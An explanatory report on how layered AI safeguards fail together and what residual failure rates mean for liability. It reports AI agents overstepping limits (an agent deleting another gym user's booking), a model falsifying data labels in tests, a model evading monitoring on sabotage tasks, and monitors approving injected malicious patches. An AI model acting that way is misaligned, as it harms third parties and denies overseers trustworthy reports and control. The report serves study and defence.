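# How often layered AI safeguards still fail, and what that means for liability

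## What safeguards do AI developers combine, and what is a residual failure?

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text and other data. It can answer questions, write software and, if someone connects it to tools, carry out tasks for a user. These abilities can also do harm. For example, a model's knowledge of biology could help someone make a vaccine or misuse a pathogen, and a model that can manage a calendar can also cancel the wrong appointment. The company that builds a model (the developer) and the business that uses it in a product (the deployer, often the same company) therefore add safeguards, which are measures to prevent or catch harmful behaviour.

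Every safeguard now in use fails some of the time, so developers combine several. Engineers call this approach defence in depth, in which harm occurs only if all of the safeguards fail at once. The combination might eliminate failures or only make them rarer, and a good deal of law depends on which it does.

### One harmful request

Suppose a member of the public asks a chatbot how to improve a method for producing a toxin. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document the company published with its flagship model in September, lists the safeguards that apply to such a request.

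In safety training, which takes place long before a user sends a request, a developer gives the model many example conversations and reinforces the responses that withhold dangerous help. OpenAI's examples include jailbreaks, which are prompts that people or other AI models craft to get around a refusal. This training spreads a tendency to refuse such requests across the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The model contains no list of forbidden requests that an engineer could read and check, so a request in an unfamiliar wording may get an unexpected answer. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed, developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it, and attackers keep finding new failures.

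When the user sends the toxin question, an input filter examines it. OpenAI uses a fast classifier, a small AI model that sorts text into categories, to decide only whether the conversation touches on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, compares the answer with a catalogue of threats and blocks high-risk responses. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a similar arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, its classifiers check every request and whatever else the model reads, including files and web search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. A less capable Claude model then often answers instead. Filters like these judge only the text, which can be the same whether a vaccine researcher or a poisoner sends it.

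If the request reaches the model, the model may refuse it, depending on how well its safety training works. The model processes the whole conversation, so its response can reflect context that a topic filter ignores. It has no information about the user's other conversations unless another safeguard supplies it, and it cannot independently check a user's claim to work in a hospital laboratory. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it assesses as higher risk.

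If the model begins to answer, output filters check what it writes. In higher-risk uses, OpenAI runs activation classifiers, which track the numerical activity inside the model as it generates text. When that activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user, runs a separate check on the content, and then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. An output filter can catch the answer to a disguised question, since the answer may be recognizably harmful even when the question isn't. It is much less effective against a user who splits a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces. Bengio and colleagues give the example of someone who asks about a car's ignition switch in one conversation and about its wiring in another.

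Only a safeguard that looks across conversations can catch misuse spread over several of them. OpenAI's monitoring systems score accounts over time, and an account that crosses a risk threshold may go to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. The company can then restrict the account's access to some capabilities, apply stricter blocking, or suspend or ban it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page gives 30 days as the default period for keeping users' data for safety monitoring. Acting against an account cannot take back answers the user has already read. It also depends on knowing who the user is, and a person can spread a project over several accounts. When a business builds its own product on OpenAI's model, OpenAI can trace misuse to an individual customer of that business only if the business attaches an identifier to its traffic.

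All of the filters share another weakness, which comes from where the developer sets the threshold for blocking. A filter can err by blocking a harmless request (a false positive) or by letting a harmful one pass (a false negative), and the share of harmful cases that a safeguard fails to stop is its miss rate. Lowering the miss rate by blocking more requests usually means blocking more harmless ones too. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an example of this tradeoff. The company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including a "safety margin" of questions that were very likely innocent. It expected this to frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to hold the model back. In August 2026 it released a retrained classifier that cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in its testing. Anthropic checked that the new version would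 still "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use research content, which leaves open the possibility of some misses.

### One task for an agent

An agent is a model that receives a goal and tools, such as a web browser or an email account, and chooses its own steps. Suppose an office manager asks an agent to reorder supplies. Her intent and the topic are both harmless, so filters that look for toxins and cyberattacks have nothing to find. But the agent might still buy from the wrong account or email a confidential price list to a supplier.

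OpenAI trains Astra to take care with consequential actions and adds a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to stop and ask the user, for instance before a purchase. The company tested this on workplace tasks designed to invite mistakes, with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files. The policy cut the share of tasks with an unintended outcome from 18.8% to 8.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol model, and from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. The reduction was smaller for Astra partly because it had less to correct. But the model also has to apply the policy itself, so the policy does nothing when the model fails to recognize that it is making a purchase. The policy also relies on the user's judgment. Bengio and colleagues note that people tend to trust automated systems more than they should, which makes a click on "approve" weaker evidence of oversight than it looks.

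Other controls sit outside the model. A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what an agent can access. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second model reviews certain commands that would run outside the sandbox and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Neither control helps much when a task, such as reordering supplies, requires real access.

Another safeguard is a monitor for misalignment, OpenAI's term for a model acting outside what its user intended. The monitor examines the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the working notes that the model writes before it acts. If it detects a potentially severe problem, it can pause or end the conversation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that users of ChatGPT or Codex may then be able to review the action, while a task running through the programming interface stops. The monitor runs alongside the agent and does not hold each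 action back for inspection, so, as OpenAI acknowledges, harm can occur before it intervenes. For some requests, the system can raise an alert but cannot link the steps into one sequence or pause them. The chain of thought is also an imperfect guide to what the model is doing. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring on certain sabotage tasks, the model sometimes succeeded.

### Where testing before release fits

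Pre-release tests are usually counted among the safeguards, although they don't block requests or pause agents. They give the developer information, which protects people only if the developer acts on it.

Tests prevent harm only if the developer acts on the results, as OpenAI reports doing with Astra. The company searched for new jailbreaks, found some that got the model to help write software exploits, and added mitigations. Four outside firms then found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. A Safety Advisory Group received an internal safeguards report and made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The company also delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the protections.

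OpenAI ran many of its published evaluations with the other safeguards off to see how the bare model behaves. A failure rate from one of those tests therefore describes a single layer and overstates what would reach the public if the other layers work. Tests can also understate failures, because the prompts may be easier than what attackers later invent and models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI cautions that seeing no failures in its tests of obedience to restrictions "does not establish that the model will respect every restriction in other settings".

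### Three kinds of failure

The toxin request and the office order fail in different ways, and a third kind of failure belongs to neither.

- **Deliberate misuse that gets through.** Someone wants harmful help and obtains it. This person can try again, rephrase and learn from each refusal.
- **Harmful responses to ordinary users.** Nobody is attacking anything. A patient gets bad advice about a blood thinner, or someone in distress gets a reply that makes matters worse. OpenAI tests for cases where no single message reveals the danger and only the conversation as a whole does. The subject may be entirely permissible and the answer simply wrong, which leaves a topic filter nothing to flag.
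- **Actions that nobody asked for.** An agent pursues a legitimate goal by a route that its user did not authorise.

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a minor case, reported by ABC News in Australia, in which an AI agent took an action its user had not requested. The man asked his agent, which ran on a Claude model, whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent discovered that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it tested the weakness by removing the person at the front of the queue, which moved the user up to third. He told the agent at once to undo the removal, but it could not restore the booking. Lu and Bengio trace the failure partly to the model's pursuit of the goal and partly to the booking system's missing check, so arguably more than one party could have prevented it.

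Prompt injection fits more than one category. An outsider hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent will read, and the agent follows them. This is better counted as deliberate misuse, because an adversary chose the attack and can keep refining it, even though to the user it looks like an action nobody asked for.

### Rates, units and risk

The residual failure rate is how often harmful behaviour still gets through when all the safeguards are working together. "How often" needs a denominator. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a system fails on one request in a thousand, and that each failure is independent of the others. If $p$ is the failure rate per request, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ requests is $1-(1-p)^n$. The same system then produces all of these figures:

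| Unit | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| One request | 0.1% |
| One agent task of 50 steps, each counting as a request | 4.9% |
| One attacker who makes 1,000 attempts | 63% |
| One user who sends 10 requests a day for a year | 97% |

A developer could truthfully advertise the top row, while a plaintiff could truthfully cite the bottom one. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which real attempts rarely are. An attacker who learns from refusals will succeed more often than it predicts, and one who repeats a hopeless prompt will succeed less often. The gap between the rows is still real, and OpenAI accounts for it in one of its own jailbreak tests, which the model passes only if it resists every attempt the attacker is allowed.

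The rate also depends on what counts as a failure. OpenAI simulated 50,319 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, and flagged misaligned behaviour by severity. There were 42 flags at level 3 or above, or 0.083% of tasks, while flags at levels 1 and 2 appeared in 14.80%. These rates differ by a factor of nearly 180, and neither measures actual harm to people.

Residual risk is the rate of each type of residual failure multiplied by the harm it typically does, summed over all types. A failure that occurs once in a thousand requests and costs someone a dollar contributes a tenth of a cent per request. One that occurs once in a million requests and costs ten million dollars contributes ten dollars, ten thousand times as much, though a tester would almost never see it. Bengio and colleagues found that developers' safety frameworks, the documents in which companies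 say how they will manage severe risks, commonly call for an analysis of residual risk, or a structured argument for safety, once the safeguards are in place. The frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limit for the result, whereas aviation and nuclear power do.

### The Swiss cheese picture

Accident researchers have long pictured defence in depth as a stack of Swiss cheese slices. Each slice is a safeguard, and each hole is a kind of case it misses. A hazard gets through only where holes in every slice line up. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) applied this picture to AI. Its technical slices are training, safeguards in the deployed product and monitoring after deployment, and its last slice is society's capacity to absorb harm.

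Three safeguards that each miss one harmful case in ten would together miss one in a thousand if they failed independently. They may not, because a disguise that gets a request past one filter can also get it past the next. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to reduce this correlated failure. Even if failures were independent, adding safeguards that each miss some cases would lower the residual failure rate but never bring it to zero.

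The case for combining safeguards is strong, but the size of the benefit is mostly unmeasured. The official 2025 update says that all current techniques are flawed and that layering them can give much stronger protection, though attacks designed to break each layer in turn can still defeat several layers. The full report of February 2026 says that technical safeguards do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts, and that preventing certain outcomes may therefore require defence in depth. It also says that there is little evidence on how well safeguards perform across real uses.

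Courts have several ways of dealing with the harm that remains when safeguard failures are rare but expected. Negligence makes a person or company liable for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, so a court has to ask whether a developer that knew the failure rate should have done more to lower it. Product liability makes a maker or seller liable for harm caused by a defective product, so a court has to ask whether a product that fails once in so many uses is defective or merely imperfect. Strict liability applies whether or not the party that caused the harm took reasonable care, so a developer is liable for every harmful failure the rule covers.

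## When do several safeguards fail together?

The figure of one in a thousand for three safeguards comes from multiplying their miss rates. Suppose each layer misses 10% of the harmful requests that reach it. Of 1,000 harmful requests, 100 get past the first layer, ten get past the second, and one gets past the third. But a 10% miss rate describes the second layer's performance on harmful requests in general, and in use that layer receives only requests that got past the first. Multiplying the rates works only if the layers are independent, which means that getting past one layer makes a request no more likely to get past the next.

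Suppose instead that 5% of harmful requests defeat every layer, perhaps because their wording resembles nothing in any layer's training examples. Each layer also misses about 5.3% of the other requests, this time independently. Each layer's overall miss rate is still 10%, because 5% plus 5.3% of the remaining 95% comes to 10%. The combined rates are very different:

| Number of layers | Combined miss rate if layers are independent | Combined miss rate if 5% of requests defeat every layer |
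|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.00% |

With three layers, fifty times as many harmful requests get through as the multiplication rule predicts. The second layer nearly halves the overall miss rate, the third lowers it by about a quarter of a percentage point, and further layers of the same kind do almost nothing. Testing each layer separately would not distinguish the two columns, because every layer has a 10% miss rate in both.

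### Why separate construction does not give independence

Software engineers worked on this problem decades before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why such versions can fail together even when the teams never communicate.

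Their central quantity, which they write as $\theta(x)$, is the proportion of all the programs that programmers might write for a task that would fail on a particular input $x$. For safeguards, it would be the share of possible layers of some kind that would miss a particular harmful request. An easy request has a $\theta$ near 0 and a very hard one has a $\theta$ near 1. If a developer picks two layers at random, the chance that both miss request $x$ is $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all requests gives

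$$P(\text{both miss}) = (\text{average of } \theta)^2 + \text{variance of } \theta .$$

The first term is the multiplication rule. The second term, the variance, measures how much difficulty differs between requests. In the 5% example, the average miss rate is 10%, so the first term is 1%. The variance is about 4.3%, which brings the sum to the 5.3% in the table.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the effect with two coins. Each lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. The conditions are equally likely, and the same one always applies to both coins. Each coin therefore lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent. The difference arises because the coins share the same condition, even though neither affects the other.

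The multiplication rule is therefore right, on average, only when every case is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications, and they warned against treating a low failure rate as a sign of independence. In one hypothetical example, a program fails on about two inputs in 10,000. Combining five versions by majority vote improves reliability roughly a hundredfold, but would improve it more than 100,000-fold if the versions failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen versions, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent.

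Their model needs care when applied to AI safeguards because it describes a majority vote, in which extra versions can make things worse if most of them fail on the same inputs. A safeguard stack usually blocks a request if any one layer flags it, so extra layers cannot raise its miss rate in this way. They can lower the rate towards the share of requests that every possible layer would miss, but not below it. The model also assumes that inputs arrive at random, whereas an attacker looks for the difficult ones. Its formula gives an average over many possible pairs, and a particular pair can do better. Two programs that fail on entirely different inputs never fail together, which is a reason to choose layers that tend to miss different requests.

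### An experiment with 27 programs

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Every program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a separate reference program.

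Six of the programs never failed, and the others were each right on more than 99% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed at once. The statistic that Knight and Leveson report implies that independent failures would have produced about 126 such tests, a tenth as many. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

One shared mistake arose in checking whether three points lay on a straight line, which the programs could do by measuring the angle at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. They made this mistake independently because that case is easy to overlook, and students from both universities shared faults of this kind.

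About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that ordinary testing may remove the faults unique to one program and leave the shared ones. A later paper, *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, examines a related tradeoff in debugging, which makes each version more reliable but can make the versions less diverse. An AI developer who repairs every safeguard against the same set of known jailbreaks may face this tradeoff too.

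The experiment covered one small problem, and most of its programmers had little professional experience. After strong criticism from supporters of N-version programming, the researchers published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, in which they accused some critics of making inaccurate statements about their work. Knight and Leveson had already cautioned that the result might not extend to other programs. They concluded only that redundancy may provide less reliability than the independence assumption predicts, not that it does not work. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) added that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to reduce correlated failures.

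### How nuclear engineers count shared causes

Nuclear engineers have the same problem with pumps, valves and emergency generators. A plant with three backup generators has little protection if one flood, or one maintenance error repeated on each machine, can disable all three. Engineers call this common-cause failure. Their simplest way to model it, the beta-factor model, divides a component's failure probability $Q$ into two parts. A fraction $\beta$ of failures comes from causes that disable every copy, and the rest are independent. For $n$ copies, the probability that all fail is approximately

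$$\beta Q + \big((1-\beta)Q\big)^n .$$

With $Q$ at 10%, $\beta$ at one half and three copies, the result is 5.01%, as in the table above. Adding copies shrinks only the second term. To shrink the first, engineers have to remove shared causes, for example by housing the generators in separate buildings or buying them from different manufacturers.

Engineers can estimate $\beta$ from records of past equipment failures, but they cannot safely assume that it is zero. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when the required failure rates are extremely low, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

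### Seven ways to align a model, and what defeats them

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for common causes of failure among alignment techniques, the methods meant to make an AI system's behaviour match what people want. They considered seven techniques and seven general conditions under which a technique might fail. For each pair, they reasoned from the technique's design, and from published experiments where these existed, about whether the technique would have a real chance of failing under that condition.

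The conditions were these:

- **Cost:** making the system safe costs more, in money or performance, than developers will pay.
- **Capability:** AI systems become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** a model learns early in its development to pretend that it shares its developers' aims.
- **Collusion:** AI systems that should check each other cooperate instead.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, produces bad behaviour in unrelated areas.
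- **Hard checking:** judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- **Generalisation:** good behaviour in training turns into something dangerous in new situations.

The table gives Dung and Mai's verdicts.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training reinforces the ones they prefer | Capability, deception, emergent misalignment, hard checking, generalisation |
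| AI feedback | An AI rates answers against written principles | The same five, plus collusion |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same six as AI feedback |
| Debate | Two AIs argue in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, hard checking, generalisation; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty | Deception, generalisation |
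| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Cost; capability and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, and the combined work trains a stronger one | Cost, generalisation |

The first three techniques share nearly all their weaknesses because they all adjust a model's behaviour after it has acquired most of its abilities. A model that is already deceptive when the feedback begins can behave well for human or AI raters. If nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one, all three techniques reinforce the wrong answers. A company that layers these techniques, which are the cheapest to add to current systems, therefore gets less protection than their number suggests.

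Dung and Mai's most promising affordable pairing is debate with representation engineering. Debate could expose a deceptive model because its opponent gains by revealing the deception. Representation engineering does not depend on a judge's ability to evaluate answers, and colluding debaters have no obvious way around it. However, Dung and Mai's table marks both techniques as vulnerable to dangerous generalisation, so the pair leaves that risk uncovered. It is also unclear whether debate works in practice. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer weaknesses in the table, but both may be too expensive or too limited for competing companies. Dung and Mai are less favourable to iterated amplification in their text than in their table, because they accept that AIs working on separate parts of a task might deceive or collude.

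Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and say that it should be revised in light of new evidence. It identifies conditions under which several techniques would fail but doesn't estimate how likely those conditions are, so two techniques that share five weaknesses are not necessarily more likely to fail together than two that share one. It also covers only methods that try to make the model itself safe, leaving out monitoring and safety evaluations, which Dung and Mai regard as promising additional layers. Their findings show that several kinds of safety training may amount to little more than one layer, but they do not establish how often a filter and a monitor fail together.

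### Different models, the same wrong answers

Many filters and monitors are themselves language models, and models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions, looking only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, the models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. Pairs from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. Using better models may therefore lower each safeguard's miss rate while making the safeguards' failures less independent.

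Later studies also found that models tend to make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 1.6% of the questions, all fifteen models were wrong. If their errors were independent and each model were wrong half the time, all fifteen would miss the same question only about once in 33,000. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

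Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted this kind of overlap into a number of independent opinions. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\phi$, their effective number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

On the main dataset the average correlation was 0.391, which makes nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The 51 items do not give a miss rate for safeguards, because the task did not involve dangerous requests and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree.

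### Measuring the safeguards themselves

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured joint failure in seven safeguards placed around a small language model. They report that, although security researchers routinely recommend layering, nobody had previously checked whether any pair of these safeguards fails on different inputs. If two layers have miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ on the same requests, the chance that both miss is

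$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures. When $\rho$ is zero, only the multiplication rule remains. In the 5% example it is about 0.47.

This correlation is hard to measure because attackers change their wording to suit each safeguard. Two safeguards may both fail to stop the same harmful behaviour but miss different prompts, so together they might stop both prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore measured separately whether attackers could get the same harmful behaviour past each safeguard, whether the safeguards missed the same prompts, and what got through the full stack.

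The baseline for the first measurement was the correlation between two independent runs of the same attack against the unprotected model. These runs tended to succeed on the same harmful behaviours, with a correlation of 0.62. The experiment could not distinguish the correlation for any pair of safeguards from this baseline. Much of the shared failure arose because some behaviours are easier than others to draw out of the model, which is the variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described. Individual pairs of safeguards may still have correlations other than 0.62, and the experiment could not separate the effect of particular pairings from other shared causes.

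When the safeguards were combined, attacks succeeded more often than the safeguards' separate results predicted, in every comparison with enough data to tell. The combined safeguards also wrongly refused 83% of harmless test requests, compared with a predicted 60%. Under the main attack, one safeguard, a separate model that classifies prompts and answers, reduced the success rate from 74% to 3% by itself. Another reduced it to 65%, and the remaining five made no clear difference. Even the classifier's miss rate depended on the attack, since a different attack with a much smaller search budget got past it 19% of the time.

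The experiment used small models that are several years old, and commercial safeguards may be better and more diverse. Attacks on complete commercial systems are a better guide to the failure rates users face today. But the experiment does show that multiplying the separately measured miss rates of real safeguards can underestimate how often they all fail together, which makes a developer's system look safer than it is.

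### Monitors that share a model with what they monitor

Two layers are most closely related when the same model does both jobs. A coding agent may write a change to a program and then review it, or an assistant may propose an action and then rate its risk. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in this position. They kept the action the same and changed only how they presented it to the reviewing model, either as new material in a fresh conversation (the baseline) or, in the other versions, as something the model had just produced.

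Models tended to judge the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own. In one coding test, a monitor was five times as likely to approve a patch that followed malicious instructions hidden in the files if the patch appeared as its own. The effect was strongest when the model had generated the action itself. Telling the model that it had written the material made little difference, and giving it more room to reason did not reliably reduce the effect.

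The researchers also measured how well GPT-5's ratings separated working code from faulty code, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. The ratings scored 0.99 in a fresh conversation, 0.89 when the model rated its code in the same response, and 0.92 when it did so in the next response. The decline is modest, but the extra leniency applied mainly to incorrect code, where review was most needed.

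Starting a fresh conversation is an easy way to reduce the bias, but it cannot remove every shared weakness. A model that does not know a method is insecure will probably miss the problem in a new conversation too. Using a different model may help, though *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) warns that models from different sources can share training data, design choices and evaluation methods. Khullar and colleagues add that developers often test monitors on a fixed set of examples written by another system, where the bias is weak or absent, so a self-monitor can look better in testing than it will be in use.

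### When an added safeguard makes matters worse

In the Swiss cheese picture, adding another slice, or safeguard, may be useless but is never harmful. This is roughly true of a filter that can only block, provided that nobody relaxes another check because the filter is there. Safety training, however, can weaken an existing safeguard, because it changes the model, whose own judgment was already one of the safeguards.

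Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, describe a model that a developer had trained to reject prompt injections. It rejected more than 90% of attacks on a standard test. Researchers then gave it a tool for deleting user accounts and hid a deletion request, presented as part of routine software testing, in the material it read. The original model refused, but the trained one carried out such deletions in 78% of these attacks. Li and Zhao argue that the training taught the model to react to suspicious words, and this request contained none. Models with this kind of training also failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original model.

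Li and Zhao are arguing a position, and they take the figures for this reversal from earlier studies. The result applies to particular defences on particular models and does not show that safety training usually backfires.

In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) simulated groups of ten AI agents. As more agents received safety instructions, an index of harmful group behaviour fell sharply in English but rose in Japanese. In further simulations across sixteen languages, the instructions had the expected protective effect in eight and no effect or the opposite effect in the other eight. The benefit in English appeared in all three model families tested, while the reversal in Japanese appeared in only one. The agents received written instructions but no new training, and the index is Fukui's own combination of measures, so the study provides little evidence of how often real products harm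 anyone. The results are still a reason for developers to test a safeguard in every language in which they offer it.

### How much imperfect layers still help

Layering is still useful. As Alotaibi and Ahmed put it, "Correlation shrinks that gain without removing it." A second layer helps whenever it stops some of the requests that the first one misses. In the 5% example, it prevents nearly half of the remaining failures. If those failures are serious and the layer is cheap, it is well worth having, even though it falls short of the 90% reduction predicted by the multiplication rule.

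In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of students, varying the agents, the underlying models and the programming languages. The 48 programs that passed the initial tests failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs made the same mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them.

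The researchers then combined the programs in every possible group of three and took the majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. Voting removed most of the rare, severe failures confined to one program, but it could not prevent the 419 failures in which at least two programs in the group made the same mistake. Ron and colleagues therefore consider the technique useful, and the results support that view, at least for a task with a precise specification.

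Safeguards have an advantage over programs that decide by majority vote, because a single layer can block a request. In the Colombian law test, a majority vote of the fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. A stack that blocks any request flagged by at least one layer can stop a harmful request that most layers miss. But it also blocks every harmless request that any layer flags by mistake, so seven safeguards together can refuse most harmless requests.

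A larger gain may come from adding layers of a different kind. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend surrounding AI components with simpler guards, some of them conventional software that engineers can understand almost completely. Li and Zhao similarly propose that a mechanism outside an agent's model should check each action against the permissions the user has granted. For the office manager's supply order, the payment system could reject any supplier not on an approved list. A misleading email might fool both the agent and an AI monitor, but it would not change the list.

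Simple guards like this work only where someone can state the limit in advance. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many guards will need AI to interpret their surroundings. A self-driving car's guard, for example, must recognise other vehicles. The layers that handle the toxin question must likewise interpret language, because no list of approved words can settle it, and they will probably miss some of the same cases. A developer can find out how many only by testing the layers together.

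## How can a very small failure rate be measured?

If a developer sends a million harmful requests through its complete stack of safeguards and none gets through, the failure rate may still be above zero, because a system that fails once in ten million requests would usually pass the same test. The developer can, however, calculate how high the rate could be before a test with no failures became unlikely.

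If every request has the same chance $p$ of causing a failure, and the requests are independent, the probability of $n$ clean tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians usually set the limit at the value of $p$ that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{which gives} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The result is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

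| Clean tests | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows in a billion requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The bound means that if the true failure rate were higher than the bound, the test would have caught at least one failure at least 95% of the time. This is different from saying that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound.

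For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports tests by Apollo Research, a firm that checks models for deception. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Allowing for sampling error alone, the rate is between about 0.10% and 0.27%. When the prompts explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Apollo saw no false labels in 20,000 runs. The explanation clearly helped, but the rate could still be as high as 0.015%, or three false labels in every 20,000 runs.

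### What persistence does to a small rate

If a system fails 0.1% of the time, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of beating it, as the earlier table shows. A developer would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to rule out a rate that high, and safety test sets typically contain only hundreds or thousands of requests.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how repeating a request affects the chance of getting a harmful answer. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreaks, to five small open models trained to refuse such requests. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each request, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful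 answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For each of the remaining requests, the $3/n$ rule still allows a failure rate of up to 0.03% per attempt.

Qwen2.5-7B matched Llama's 1.6% failure rate on single answers, but after 10,000 attempts it had failed on 63.9% of requests, about ten percentage points less than Llama. The models were tested without filters, so these figures don't estimate failure rates for commercial products. They show that a test with one answer per request can miss most of the requests on which a model would eventually fail.

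### Why testing alone cannot establish the lowest rates

Engineers who build software for aircraft and reactors met this problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculated what a clean record implies about the future. If a program has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, and the observer knows nothing else about it, the probability that it will run for another $t$ hours without failing is

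$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

A system that has run for a thousand hours without a failure therefore has only an even chance of running for a thousand more without one. By the same formula, a system that has handled a million requests without a failure has about one chance in a thousand of handling the next billion without one.

Civil aviation commonly requires less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that demonstrating the rate by testing alone would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies of the system running at once.

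AI services accumulate experience much faster. According to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance could appear thousands of times daily, so a developer could in principle measure a very low rate within days of release. But the failures would be happening to real users, and the developer would have to recognise them among billions of ordinary messages.

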